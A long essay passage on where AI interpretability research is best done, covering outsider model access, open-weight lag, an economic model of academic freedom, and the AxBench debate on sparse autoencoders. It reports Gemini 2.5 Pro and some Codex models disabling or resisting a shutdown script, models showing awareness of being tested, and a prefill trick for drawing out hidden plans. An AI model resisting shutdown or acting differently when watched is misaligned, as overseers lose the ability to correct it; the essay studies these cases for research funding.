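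| Training data and reinforcement-learning transcripts | See what the model learned from and what it did while training rewarded it | Tracing a behaviour back to its cause in training |

A company can grant a higher level of access without granting every lower one. For example, it can sell fine-tuning as a service while keeping the weights private, and it could let outsiders record activations on its own computers. In practice, an outsider usually gets only text from a closed model and the first four levels from an open-weight one.

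Researchers can learn useful things about a model from text alone. The DeepMind team needed only text to work out why Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled its shutdown script. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also reports that one of the best ways to get secret knowledge out of a model is to write the start of its answer, such as "My secret plan is", and let it continue. This requires some control over the model's output but no access to its internals.

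The last level in the table is the hardest for outsiders to get. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success, and labs keep huge collections of transcripts of these attempts. The DeepMind team searched the transcripts from Gemini 3 Pro's training for strange behaviour. They found some awareness of being tested and what they call model frustration, including the line "My trust in reality is fading". Anything the model learned at this stage should show up somewhere in the transcripts, but people outside Google can't read them.

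This kind of access also makes lab researchers more productive. The DeepMind team attributes part of the success of Lindsey's team at Anthropic to being among the first to examine the internals of new frontier models, with access to private training data. Lindsey's team is likely to find something interesting there, so it can explore without a clear goal. The DeepMind team also credits the good judgement of Lindsey's team, but a funder should be careful about crediting a lab's output entirely to the talent of its staff, because the same people might achieve less elsewhere.

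Outsiders can do quite sophisticated work if they have the weights of two versions of a model. In a project at the MATS training programme, Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin compared a base model with a version that developers had trained to reason at length. The two differed most at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back to correct itself. The researchers guessed that the base model already knew how to backtrack but not when. They then let the base model write and used the reasoning model only to signal when to backtrack. This recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. The project needed both sets of weights but no training data or transcripts.

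How a funder pays for computing may affect how much access researchers get to models. *Open Science, Closed Models* (Trišović and Sivaloganathan, 2026) analysed 104,226 scientific papers from 2018 to 2025 that cite foundation models. In papers supported by hardware or supercomputer time, researchers were more likely to modify or build on a model, and more likely to use open-weight models. In papers supported by cloud credits from industry, researchers were more likely to rely on closed models, which they can reach only through the company's interface, and no more likely to modify or build on them.

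These are associations, and they may arise because scientists who already want to use GPT apply for credits. The papers also cover all of science, and interpretability is only a tiny part. Still, the result fits the needs of interpretability research, because free credits for a closed model provide only text output, which is enough for very few interpretability tasks, while time on a university cluster lets a researcher examine a model's internals and change them.

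### What open-weight models offer and how far they lag

With an open-weight model, an outsider can record activations, compute gradients, read the weights and fine-tune without asking permission, for as long as the project takes. Other people can repeat the experiment on exactly the same model. But the outsider usually doesn't get the training data, the reinforcement-learning transcripts or the versions saved during training, and the model isn't the one most people talk to when they use ChatGPT or Claude.

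Open-weight models are also less capable. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best of them had lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The estimate is based on its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The average gap on the index was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the lag had widened slightly since October 2025.

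Four months may be too optimistic. *How far behind are open models?*, by the team that runs the coding benchmark WeirdML, uses 17 benchmarks to measure how long open models took to match each score after a closed model first reached it. The lag was 4–6 months on benchmarks with public questions but 8–10 months on those with private questions. One likely reason is that developers of open models train, deliberately or not, on material that resembles the public tests. The longer figure may be too high, because outside companies often host the open models for private tests and may run them slightly badly. Some of the "private" questions have also reached the closed labs, which could exaggerate their lead.

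The lag also varies by subject. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at 6–7 months for cyber capabilities. The cyber lag matters here because several of the incidents that pushed Anthropic's team towards applied work involved models using cyber exploits.

How much this lag matters depends on the task. It hardly affects a three-year project to develop a better way to find circuits. It makes a pre-release audit impossible, because the auditor has to examine one particular model in the weeks before customers get it. It delays work on newly discovered misbehaviour but doesn't prevent it. If a behaviour appears only above some level of ability, outsiders can't start studying it until open models reach that level, and by then the labs may have released several newer models.

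Outsiders also need to be able to run the model. According to Tunguz, a technology investor, the open-weight model Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 5.6 TB, which would fill 70 A100 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, the model still needs 18 of them. A researcher with four of these GPUs has 320 GB and can't load it.

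The problem was less severe in 2025. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, which fits on four such GPUs at one byte per weight, scored within two points of OpenAI's o3 on Epoch AI's index when it came out that July. Epoch AI's figure of a four-month lag applies to the best open-weight models, so the lag is now longer for anyone with a typical academic allocation.

### What closed models keep out of reach

The DeepMind team acknowledges that it benefits from having frontier models, their training data and a lot of computing power. It considers these advantages when choosing projects, and looks particularly for ones it thinks it can do better than outside researchers. It still believes that its general approach works elsewhere. Simple methods such as prompting and probing may even suit outsiders better, because these methods need less computing power and engineering.

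Working at a lab gives access to only one company's models, though. In follow-up work, the nonprofit Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models, which specialise in coding, occasionally resisted shutdown even when the prompt said clearly that shutdown took priority. That change had always worked on Gemini. DeepMind's researchers wrote that they couldn't really investigate the difference because the Codex models are closed. They could only speculate that a model trained on coding problems might treat the script as another puzzle to solve.

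An organisation with text-only access therefore found a result that Google DeepMind's interpretability team, one of the best equipped in the world, could not explain. Google DeepMind is also an outsider to OpenAI's models.

Restrictions on commercial models can also affect researchers who don't study their internals. Interpretability researchers increasingly use models such as Claude to write code or label thousands of neurons. In June 2026, users read in the safety documentation for Claude Fable 5 that Anthropic planned to identify requests "targeting frontier LLM development" and make the model less helpful with them without telling the user. Fortune (2026) describes this as a silent switch to a less capable model, while Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* says the model would give subtly worse answers.

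Anthropic said the policy was meant to enforce its terms of service, which forbid customers to build competing models with Claude. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* explains that, without enforcement, those terms restrain only the people who care about obeying them. Critics feared that the policy would stop academics from testing the model or doing AI research in the public interest. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the nonprofit Fast.ai, proposed instead that the leading lab agree not to use its own best model for frontier AI work and that everyone else have access to it.

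Anthropic soon apologised and said it would make the safeguards visible. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, welcomed this but thought it would be much better to drop the restriction altogether.

The secrecy was the worst part for research. Suppose a student asks Claude to label 10,000 features, and the model gives poor labels because it misclassifies the project as an attempt to build a rival. The student might conclude that the features have no clear meaning. If the restriction were visible, the student would at least know to use another model. The complaints were about AI research in general, so harm to interpretability is plausible but still needs evidence. For now, a sensible precaution is to repeat part of any automated labelling with an open-weight model.

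### Do results from open models carry over?

Outsiders could have plenty of GPUs and a good open-weight model and still waste their time if what they learn isn't true of frontier models. Running the same experiment on both kinds of model would test this directly. The available evidence is less direct and rather mixed.

Methods developed on small models have a fairly good record of working on large ones. SAEs first showed promise on a toy network that almost any university could have trained. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, they kept working when researchers scaled them up to frontier models, and Anthropic later used them to audit Claude Sonnet 4.5. Working at scale is a low bar, though, because a tool can meet it and still be disappointing.

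Hua's team has also steered against test awareness in an open-weight model, and Anthropic has done so in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Outsiders can therefore work on the same problem as a lab with the same kind of tool, though a direction found in one model may not represent the same thing in the other.

Findings about a particular behaviour seem less likely to hold across models. In Gemini 2.5 Pro, the behaviour came from confusion and a clearer prompt fixed it, but this explanation did not fully hold for Codex. Both are products of frontier labs, so the use of a weak open model does not explain the difference. Doubts about whether a university's result on Qwen applies to Claude therefore also apply to DeepMind's result on Gemini.

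Sometimes the older model doesn't have the behaviour. Researchers had theorised for years that models might act differently during tests, but they saw only minor signs of it before 2025, so a university group that wanted to study it in 2023 would have had nothing to examine. Outsiders can now train the behaviour into an open-weight model, as Hua's team did. The DeepMind team thinks such models are far from perfect but good enough for useful projects, and it wants researchers to justify using them as strongly as they would justify studying tiny models.

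Another of the DeepMind team's arguments supports work by outsiders, although the team didn't intend it to. The team thinks interpretability contributes to safety mostly through methods. It expects most facts about today's models, including Gemini, not to be directly useful, because these models differ so much from the future systems it worries about. Insiders and outsiders are therefore making much the same bet, that a method that works on their current model will work on a more advanced one. If a technique works on an open-weight model but fails on a closed one eight months ahead, it probably would have failed on AGI too.

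I find this persuasive for methods, but it doesn't help anyone who needs to know about a particular model. OpenAI, or someone it gives access to, would have to find out why some Codex models still disable the script.

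## Comparing time horizons and what researchers are rewarded for

A student with four GPUs and an open-weight model can do a lot of interpretability research, provided someone keeps funding the work while the results are poor. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has studied tiny networks and still can't fully explain one with 432 weights. How long an institution tolerates such slow progress depends on its funding sources and on what its researchers are expected to produce.

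### How long each institution waits

Google DeepMind's interpretability team wants its work to be useful within about ten years. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team especially values work that becomes useful in two to five years, because AGI might arrive that soon and the team thinks those are the most important cases to influence. It would want frequent feedback even if AGI were 20 years away, because it believes long-term progress usually breaks into shorter steps.

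The team also sets a much tighter time limit for exploratory projects, in which researchers follow their curiosity. It aims to stop exploring after two weeks and look for a proxy task that could confirm the insight. If the researchers find one, the project can continue for much longer; otherwise, they try another approach or project. The team expects the right limit to vary between researchers.

Anthropic's team has a shorter horizon, of 18 months at most, for the applied work that Lindsey described when announcing the change of priorities.

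University researchers have longer contracts. An American doctorate in computer science usually takes five or six years, an ordinary federal research grant often lasts about three, and a professor with tenure can work on one question for decades. But these periods contain shorter deadlines, because students need papers to get jobs and the large AI conferences together offer a submission deadline every few months.

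Nonprofits have no standard contract and can work on a question for as long as their funders renew the grants. A nonprofit with one patient donor may be freer than a university, while another may have to look for money every year. PIRAMID, a small research group seeking supporters, calls its work fundamental science but has published targets for the next 6–12 months. The targets aren't binding, since it expects to revise some of its bets, but they suggest that a group asking for money has to offer short-term goals, even for work on learning theory, which has no natural end date.

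### Are universities patient and labs impatient?

University researchers spend less time on each project than the length of their contracts suggests. In the survey by Hao and colleagues, the median project on foundation models took 123 days. The survey covered published papers, some of them from industry, so it doesn't measure how long academics could have continued. Still, that median is hard to reconcile with the idea that researchers typically spend years on one question before publishing.

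Publication also rewards some kinds of progress more than others. Gao admits that a stricter test of a circuit rarely makes a paper look more impressive. A student who spends a year making an explanation pass that test could end up with a less exciting paper than one who finds a new circuit and tests it loosely. So could a student who spends two years on a tiny network and concludes that nobody yet knows how to explain it. ARC could publish that conclusion as an open challenge, but a student with a thesis to finish may not want to risk ending up with it.

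The labs have paid for some long projects. An October 2023 paper in the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, Anthropic's collection of interpretability research, used an SAE to extract features from a one-layer transformer. More than two and a half years later, the June 2026 edition of *Circuits Updates*, in which Anthropic's interpretability team shares early results, still included new work on SAEs. OpenAI has also paid for Gao's work on circuit sparsity, which is among the most ambitious interpretability research.

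DeepMind's team was also patient with SAEs, and regrets some of that patience. The team feels it learned little about the central promise of SAEs in the six months after Anthropic's 2023 paper. It now thinks it would have progressed much faster with proxy tasks and that it made significant tactical errors, which more time alone would not have fixed.

Labs can pursue long-term research, but they rarely commit to continuing it. Anthropic's team pursued a long-term agenda for years, then changed its priorities substantially within about a year. Its reasons may be good, and *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* presents DeepMind's change as the team's own judgement, so neither case shows managers overruling reluctant researchers. But even if a lab has continued a project for three years, a funder can't count on it to continue for five. A tenured professor can commit their own time for that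 long, though usually not a student's, and still has to find the money.

### What patient funding did for life scientists

The effect of patient funding on research quality is hard to measure because the best researchers are also the most likely to get it. In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) tried to separate the effect of funding from that of researchers' ability by comparing two groups of academic life scientists. One group was funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), an American charity that tolerates early failure. The other had grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, with short review cycles, predefined deliverables and little forgiveness for failure at renewal.

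According to Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *make better science less limits longer time* (2009), a blog post about an early version of the study, the HHMI group consisted of 73 scientists whose support began in 1993, 1994 or 1995, and the researchers followed their work through 2006. A follow-up shorter than these ten-plus years could have missed the projects that long-term funding is meant to support.

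These scientists had strong reputations before HHMI chose them, so a simple comparison would have exaggerated the benefit. Azoulay and his co-authors corrected for this in two ways. They used propensity-score weighting, estimating from each scientist's record how likely they were to be chosen, then using the estimates to make the comparison group resemble the chosen one. They also used difference-in-differences, comparing how much each group changed. As an invented example, if the HHMI scientists went from four high-impact papers each to seven, while similar NIH scientists went from three to four, the estimated effect would be two papers, because one of the three extra papers would probably have appeared anyway.

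Azoulay and colleagues found that the HHMI scientists produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate than the comparable NIH scientists. The HHMI scientists also changed the direction of their research in ways that suggested they were exploring new lines of inquiry.

The study has several weaknesses as a guide to interpretability. Its sample of 73 elite scientists is small and unusual. Neither statistical method can fully correct for things HHMI's selectors noticed that aren't in the data, such as an unpublished idea that was about to succeed. HHMI's support also brings prestige and money, either of which could help a scientist write influential papers. And interpretability researchers, unlike biologists, have to worry that AGI will arrive before they can follow a failed experiment with another.

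Both groups in the study were academics, and the difference between them came from the terms of their support. A funder that moves a project to a university therefore won't give researchers time for long-term work if the grant has annual deliverables and a harsh renewal process. Making the grant longer may not be enough either. A foundation that offers five years of money but demands a success every year has copied only part of HHMI's arrangement, which combined several features, and the study can't show how much each contributed.

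### A model of when freedom is worth having

*Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation* (Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein, 2008) offers a theory of which research belongs in universities and which in firms. Economists usually justify public funding of basic research by pointing out that firms can't capture all its benefits. Aghion et al. set this argument aside to ask whether universities would still have a role if firms did capture all the benefits. Their answer depends on who chooses what a scientist works on.

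In the model, a line of research has several stages, all of which must succeed to yield a product worth *V*. At each stage, a scientist can do the practical work, which succeeds with probability *p*, or follow another interest that doesn't advance the project. The scientist learns which they prefer only after seeing the idea from the previous stage, and they prefer the practical work with probability *α*. Doing the work they like less makes them unhappy by an amount *z*, measured in money.

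A university lets the scientist choose, so it only has to pay the base wage *R*, which is what the scientist could earn in another profession. The practical work gets done only if the scientist happens to prefer it. At the last stage, the university's expected return is therefore

*αpV* − *R*

A firm always assigns the practical work. Scientists know that they might dislike it, with probability 1 − *α*, so they ask for an extra (1 − *α*)*z* before joining. The firm's expected return is

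*pV* − *R* − (1 − *α*)*z*

The firm does better when (1 − *α*)*pV* is larger than (1 − *α*)*z*, which simplifies to *pV* > *z*. The probability *α* cancels because the firm's authority matters only when the scientist would rather do something else. In those cases the firm gains *pV* and must compensate the scientist with *z*.

*V* is the value of the finished product, so this exact rule applies only to the last stage. Success at an earlier stage earns only the right to attempt the next one. Aghion and his co-authors call the value of that right *Π*, which accounts for future wages and possible failures. A firm is the better place for an earlier stage when *pΠ* > *z*. *Π* is smaller at earlier stages but *z* stays the same, so firms tend to have the advantage in late stages and universities in early ones.

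A four-stage project with invented numbers illustrates this. Each stage succeeds half the time if someone does the practical work, and an academic chooses that work half the time. The final product is worth 100, the base wage is 2 and *z* is 10, so a firm must pay a wage of 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 7. The calculation starts from the last stage because each stage's value depends on the value of the next.

| Stage | Value of success | Firm's expected return | University's expected return | Better home |
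|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 0.5 × 100 − 7 = 43 | 0.25 × 100 − 2 = 23 | Firm |
| 3 | 43 | 0.5 × 43 − 7 = 14.5 | 0.25 × 43 − 2 = 8.75 | Firm |
| 2 | 14.5 | 0.5 × 14.5 − 7 = 0.25 | 0.25 × 14.5 − 2 = 1.63 | University |
| 1 | 1.63 | 0.5 × 1.63 − 7 = −6.19 | 0.25 × 1.63 − 2 = −1.59 | Neither |

Firms should do the last two stages and a university should do stage 2. Stage 1 loses money at either, though less at a university, so a funder would need a reason outside the calculation to pay for it, such as a belief that the work will also help other projects.

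If the final value doubles to 200, stage 1 becomes worth doing at a university, with an expected return of about 1.2, but stage 2 now belongs in a firm. In this model, firms should take over more valuable projects earlier, because more is lost when an academic turns to other work. So a project's importance is not by itself a good argument for giving it to a university.

Firms can also take over too soon. In one of the paper's examples, with eight stages and a variable number of scientists, the best plan keeps the first three stages in academia, and the project succeeds 7.8% of the time. If a firm takes over after the first stage, the success rate falls to 4.4%. The firm pays higher wages, so it hires only about two scientists for the second stage, and they have a 20% chance of success. Academia would have a 50% chance, partly because academic scientists cost nothing in the example and a university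 can hire as many as it likes.

Aghion and colleagues also consider that a scientist who ignores the current project might start a useful new one, which adds an expected benefit to academic freedom. In the four-stage example, a firm does better at stage 3 because *pΠ* (21.5) exceeds *z* (10). If academic detours were worth more than 11.5 on average, that stage would belong in a university too.

The paper cites a study of 49 venture-backed firms, only one of which changed its core line of business. It treats this finding as only suggestive, since the study hardly tests the paper's theory. The finding is still a reason for funders not to expect a startup such as Goodfire to follow every interesting side result.

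*The Public and Private Sectors in the Process of Innovation*, a later paper by Aghion, Dewatripont and colleagues, applies the model to mouse genetics. Its first prediction is that private researchers concentrate on late-stage projects that lead to patents. A similar test for interpretability would compare what universities and companies do with a tool that everyone can use, such as Gemma Scope 2.

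### Where the model fits interpretability badly

The firm in this model cares only about money, and it receives the whole value of the final product. Neither assumption fits safety research well. If an audit stops a company from releasing a dangerous AI model, most of the benefit may go to people who never pay the company anything.

Suppose a lab captures only 25 of the 100 in the example, and everything else stays the same. It would still do the last stage, for a profit of 0.5 × 25 − 7 = 5.5. It would drop stage 3, because 0.5 × 5.5 − 7 is a loss of 4.25. Someone who counts the full benefit would still want stage 3 done, and a university could do it with an expected return of 8.75. This is a stronger reason for outside funding than academic freedom alone, but it doesn't prove that the work must happen at a university. A funder could also pay a lab to do it, with an expected return of 14.5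 if the lab did assign people to it.

Anthropic and DeepMind also say they care about safety, and some of their researchers joined for that reason. If a lab counts public benefits as its own, it will pay for more early work than the calculation predicts. A funder can judge whether a lab does this by what it keeps funding when money or staff are short.

Lab researchers also have more freedom than the simplest version of the model allows. Gao could work on ambitious interpretability at OpenAI, and DeepMind's team chose its problems partly by asking what it does best. Aghion and his co-authors account for this by assuming that a manager must make an effort to learn which work would be most valuable. A manager who hasn't made that effort leaves the choice to the scientist. Managers make more effort as a project nears its payoff, so scientists lose freedom and have to be paid more.

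This resembles what has happened at Anthropic, although it doesn't prove the theory. When interpretability was mostly a long-term hope, the team worked on a long-term agenda. Now that models have misbehaved in the real world, the company gains more from assigning particular people to investigate specific incidents. The economists' point about commitment still applies, because a firm sets a scientist's pay before it decides how closely to supervise, and nothing stops it from supervising more closely later.

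The theory counts wages as the only expense and leaves out the cost of computing, which is one reason it never implies that a project should move from a firm to a university. In interpretability this move can make sense, as it did when OpenAI paid to train weight-sparse transformers and then published them for others to study. An early stage of research can be both expensive and slow to produce benefits, and academic freedom doesn't help much with the expense.

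Time is also left out, so a success in year eight counts as much as one in year one. That is a strange assumption for anyone who thinks AGI could arrive in two to five years. If each of the four stages took two years, the final result would take eight years, which is longer than that whole period.

Suppose the example also has a crude deadline, with a one-in-five chance at each stage that success comes too late to be useful. This lowers the chance of a useful success at each stage from 0.5 to 0.4. Firms would still do the last two stages, with expected returns of 33 and 6.2. Stage 2 would no longer be worth doing anywhere, because even a university could expect to lose about 0.8 on it.

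So short timelines make all the work less valuable, especially the early stages that suit universities. This supports DeepMind's preference for near-term work if its timelines are right. Someone who expects AGI in 2045 can use the same model with otherwise the same numbers, find that most of the penalty disappears, and reasonably fund the mathematician. Supporters of ambitious work could also object that stages don't have to take two years. If AI tools make it much faster to interpret neurons, as Cammarata's results suggest they might, then work that was too slow in 2023 may now fit before the deadline.

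### Pay, access and the move into labs

The argument that universities are cheaper depends on scientists accepting less money in exchange for freedom. Aghion and colleagues rely on a 2004 study by Stern, who looked at biologists with new doctorates and more than one job offer. He compared offers made to the same person, so differences in ability between scientists could not explain the differences in pay. Jobs that allowed some independent research or encouraged publication paid roughly 20–30% less.

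This method includes only people willing to consider both kinds of job. Some scientists may refuse to work for a company at any salary, so only a university can hire them. Stern's figure may therefore underestimate how much universities gain from offering freedom.

Applying the 20–30% figure to interpretability researchers would be a mistake. Frontier labs compete for a small number of people, so they may pay far above academic salaries for reasons unrelated to freedom. A very high salary may only reflect another lab's interest in hiring the researcher, so it doesn't show that the researcher hated giving up their own agenda.

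Biologists in Stern's study usually lost some choice of project when they joined a company. But an interpretability researcher who wants to know why Claude recognises tests may have more choice at Anthropic than at a university, because a university can't give them Claude's weights. For this person, *z* might be zero or even negative. If *z* is zero in the four-stage example, a firm can pay the base wage of 2 and run every stage at a profit, with expected returns of 48, 22, 9 and 2.5, so the university has no advantage left.

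A theorist at ARC who wants to define what counts as an explanation is in nearly the opposite position. The theorist needs little of the access a lab offers, and lab managers could at any time ask for help with an urgent audit. Here *z* could be large. A funder can't tell these people apart by looking at average pay in the two sectors, but can ask each one what they would work on if nobody assigned them a project.

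Rising pay can also reduce early-stage research even if no one joins an interpretability team at a lab. In the model, academia can support work one stage earlier than firms only if *αz* is greater than the base wage *R*. In the example, *αz* is 5 and *R* is 2. If ordinary AI engineering jobs raised the wage that researchers could earn elsewhere to 6, universities would have to match it and could no longer support work at that earlier stage. They would do less early-stage research even if their staff valued academic freedom as much as before.

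In 2026, labs appeared to be looking outside for interpretability talent. OpenAI's talks with Goodfire could bring in a whole team at once if they led to an acquisition. Labs can also draw on people through fellowships. The SAE work by Kevin Der, Harish Kamath and Ben Thompson in the June *Circuits Updates*, for example, came through the Anthropic Fellows Program. Anthropic is also meeting some of its need for safety researchers by reassigning its own staff.

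These cases provide little evidence about professors, because Goodfire is a startup and people can join a fellowship without permanently leaving a university. They also don't separate pay from access. A funder could test which matters more by repeating Stern's comparison with interpretability researchers who hold offers from both a lab and a university. The study would record the salary, freedom to choose projects, right to publish and access to models that each job offers.

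Why researchers leave academia would affect how a funder tries to keep them there. A seven-year grant may keep someone who would leave because a three-year grant is too short, but a grant of any length probably won't keep someone who would leave to study an unreleased model.

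## Weighing openness and independent checking

Where researchers work also affects how much of their work other people can see. A funder needs to ask separately who can build on a result and who can check it, although people often describe openness as a single quality that universities have and companies lack.

Outsiders may be able to build on a company's research without being able to check its claims. When Anthropic released the code for a tool that reads out the concepts a model represents, outsiders could apply the tool to open-weight models and improve it, but they still couldn't check a claim about what the tool finds inside Claude. A company could instead let an auditor inspect a closed model under a confidentiality agreement. The auditor could then check the company's claim, but nobody else could use the model for new research.

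### What labs publish and what they keep

Labs often publish their methods and sometimes their code, but they usually withhold the weights of their best models, the training data, and any sparse autoencoders (SAEs) they trained on those models. Google DeepMind, for example, releases the weights of its Gemma models and the Gemma Scope SAEs but keeps Gemini's weights private.

Outsiders can check work on Gemma without asking anyone. In *Steering LLMs?* (May 2026), Jørgensen and Hansen, at a university in Denmark, repeated part of a Stanford test of DeepMind's SAEs. They downloaded the model and the SAEs, picked 100 features at random, and got scores largely consistent with Stanford's. But they couldn't find out whether DeepMind had trained Gemma Scope on the posts they used in their own experiments, which came from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. This matters because an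 SAE probably learns clearer features for topics it has seen often.

Outsiders can't reproduce Anthropic's 2025 experiment on test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, because nobody outside the company has the model's weights or the sparse autoencoder needed to repeat it. But Anthropic published the method, the number of scenarios and the rates of misbehaviour, which is enough for someone to try the same idea on another model.

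Small omissions can also prevent a check. The Stanford team could not test the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 because the labels for that model's SAE features were unavailable. A later benchmark, *MAxBench* (2026), relies entirely on SAEs released by others, including one from Goodfire for a Llama model. So outsiders mostly test the tools that companies choose to release, and companies have little reason to release their worst ones.

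### Why outsiders should check the labs' methods

A lab that studies its own model has reasons to prefer some answers. If the model looks safe, the lab can release it on schedule. If the lab's interpretability tools seem to work, its safety claims become more convincing to customers, regulators and investors. Researchers at universities and nonprofits don't sell the model, so they are better placed to test the methods before anyone relies on them.

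The case for independent checking holds even if lab researchers are honest. In the Sonnet 4.5 audit, Anthropic's team made every experimental choice, from the scenarios to the steering strength, and reasonable alternatives could have changed the result. A sceptical student could try those alternatives on an open-weight model, but only Anthropic's staff can try them on Claude, unless the company lets outside evaluators work inside it.

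People disagree about how much a lab's business influences its interpretability team. In the comments under Hobbhahn and Chan's *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* (2023), one participant guessed that Anthropic's team felt substantial pressure to do work that would excite colleagues working to make models more capable. Another guessed that the team had almost full control over its research directions, and that the company influenced it mostly through hiring and culture. But hiring and culture can also affect which results a team expects and how hard it looks for mistakes, so there is still a case for outside checks even if the second participant was right.

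### AxBench: a university tests a popular method

SAEs show what independent checking can achieve. By January 2025, researchers had been training them on language models for well over a year, but nobody had a standard way to compare them with simpler methods. *AxBench*, by a team mostly at Stanford, provided one (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025).

AxBench uses two Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion weights, and the public Gemma Scope sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Its main dataset has 500 concepts taken from existing labels for SAE features. The first of its two tasks is concept detection, in which a method has to tell from a model's activations whether a text contains a concept. The second is steering, in which the method has to make the model work a concept such as baseball into its answer to an unrelated instruction.

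A language model rated each steered answer 0, 1 or 2 on three questions: whether it included the concept, whether it followed the instruction, and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer with ratings of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5. If any rating is zero, the score is zero, so a method can't score well by steering so hard that the model writes "baseball" over and over.

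The simplest baseline for steering was a prompt that asked the model to include the concept. Fine-tuning was another baseline, including LoRA, which uses less compute because it trains only a small set of added weights. Difference-in-means takes the average activations on texts with the concept and subtracts the average on texts without it, the same kind of subtraction that Anthropic used on its pairs of prompts. The team also tested its own method, ReFT-r1, which learns a single direction from labelled examples.

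Wu and colleagues found that SAEs did badly at both detecting concepts and steering. Difference-in-means and similar methods were best at detection. Prompting was best at steering, followed by fine-tuning. On the larger model, at the earlier of the two layers they tested, the steering scores out of 2 were 1.075 for prompting, 0.602 for LoRA, 0.322 for difference-in-means and 0.191 for SAEs.

AxBench was somewhat unfavourable to SAEs. Difference-in-means and ReFT-r1 learn from examples labelled with the concept, whereas an SAE learns its features without labels. AxBench therefore tests SAEs only where a researcher already knows what to look for, and DeepMind's team also found them weak in that setting. Prompting has an advantage too, because developers train these models to follow instructions.

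### The replies to AxBench

Four months later, *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) argued that the Stanford team had steered with the wrong features. Some features respond to a concept in the text the model reads but have little useful effect on what it writes. For example, one feature responds strongly to the word "primary", but turning it up either had no apparent effect or made the model write "school school school". Another feature promotes the word "hair", and turning it up moderately produced a sensible sentence about a girl with messy hair.

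To find features of the second kind, Arad and her co-authors gave the model the neutral opening "In my experience," and amplified one feature. They measured how much more likely the model became to produce the words associated with that feature. They called the result an output score and discarded features that scored low.

| Steering method on the 9-billion-weight Gemma 2 | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
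|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE, as Wu and colleagues tested it | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, as Arad and colleagues tested it, with no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, with Arad and colleagues' strictest filter | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, which is true relative to Stanford's scores. But their SAEs already did much better than Stanford's before any filtering. The strictest filter improved steering over their own unfiltered scores by 86% at layer 20 and only 21% at layer 31, so the rest of the gain over Stanford's scores came from something else in their set-up.

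The filter also makes the task easier by removing concepts. In a separate test on random features, even a much looser filter discarded about 60% of them. Someone who wants to steer towards a particular concept may have no suitable feature left, although they could mention any concept in a prompt.

*From Input to Output* (2026) allows for this problem by measuring how the average score changes with the share of concepts a filter keeps. Its new filter uses a language model to judge what activates each feature and what the feature changes. This filter did 30.5% better than the output score and 23.2% better than no filter. If both percentages use the same measure, the output score did about 6% worse than no filter. That test used the smaller Gemma model, so it doesn't directly contradict the earlier result, but it makes the output score look less reliable.

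Jørgensen and Hansen instead suspected the labels. They relabeled features by matching them with users' tags on Stack Exchange posts, then kept the 50 best matches from each of 11 forums. They also tuned the steering strength separately for each feature. With these changes, SAEs steered about as well as LoRA on several forums, though still not as well as prompting. Removing the output score from their procedure made only a modest difference.

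Jørgensen and Hansen's result answers a different question from Stanford's. Wu and colleagues started with a list of concepts and tested whether SAEs could steer towards them, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen started with the SAE and picked the features that best matched some label. They have shown that an SAE contains some features that do what their labels suggest, which is useful to people who want to understand a model, but not that an SAE can steer towards whatever a user asks for.

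The original finding therefore partly holds. Prompting still beats SAEs at steering, but better feature selection makes the gap much smaller. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) also found that selecting features improved steering in three open-weight models, although the relative gain was smallest in the largest.

For a funder, the main attraction of this episode is its low cost. Researchers in several countries corrected one another within two years, and none of them needed a lab's permission. Jørgensen and Hansen developed their code on a gaming graphics card and could run most of their experiments in under 24 hours each on a single machine with data-centre GPUs. Anyone can browse the Stanford team's dictionaries on Neuronpedia's *AxBench* page. But all of this depended on DeepMind releasing Gemma and Gemma Scope, and nobody outside Anthropic can run the same comparison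 on Claude's SAEs.

### Labs report failures, and universities like successes

Labs have published quite a few of their own disappointing results, which weakens the argument about conflicts of interest. DeepMind's team published some on SAEs. Anthropic published mixed results on feature steering in 2024, which Wu and colleagues cite, and also published the unflattering steering result for Sonnet 4.5.

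These examples show that labs will criticise their own methods. They are weaker evidence that a lab would publish a finding that seriously threatened a product, because announcing that SAEs are disappointing does DeepMind very little harm. The Sonnet 4.5 result is better evidence, since it concerned a model that Anthropic was about to sell. But the result was fairly mild, and outsiders can't know what a lab has decided not to publish.

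Academics also have an incentive to report positive results. A commenter under Hobbhahn and Chan's post pointed out that universities judge researchers by their productivity, which encourages researchers to choose topics where success looks likely. Suppose, for illustration, that ten university groups test a method that doesn't work, and each has a 10% chance of getting a misleadingly good result. The chance that at least one does is about 65%. If only groups with good results publish, readers won't see the failures.

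Both sides of the AxBench dispute had something to gain from a clear winner, and their papers show traces of it. The Stanford team tested SAEs against its own new method, which did well on both tasks. Jørgensen and Hansen wrote in their title that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines", although prompting, the simplest baseline, still won. Both papers report these facts openly.

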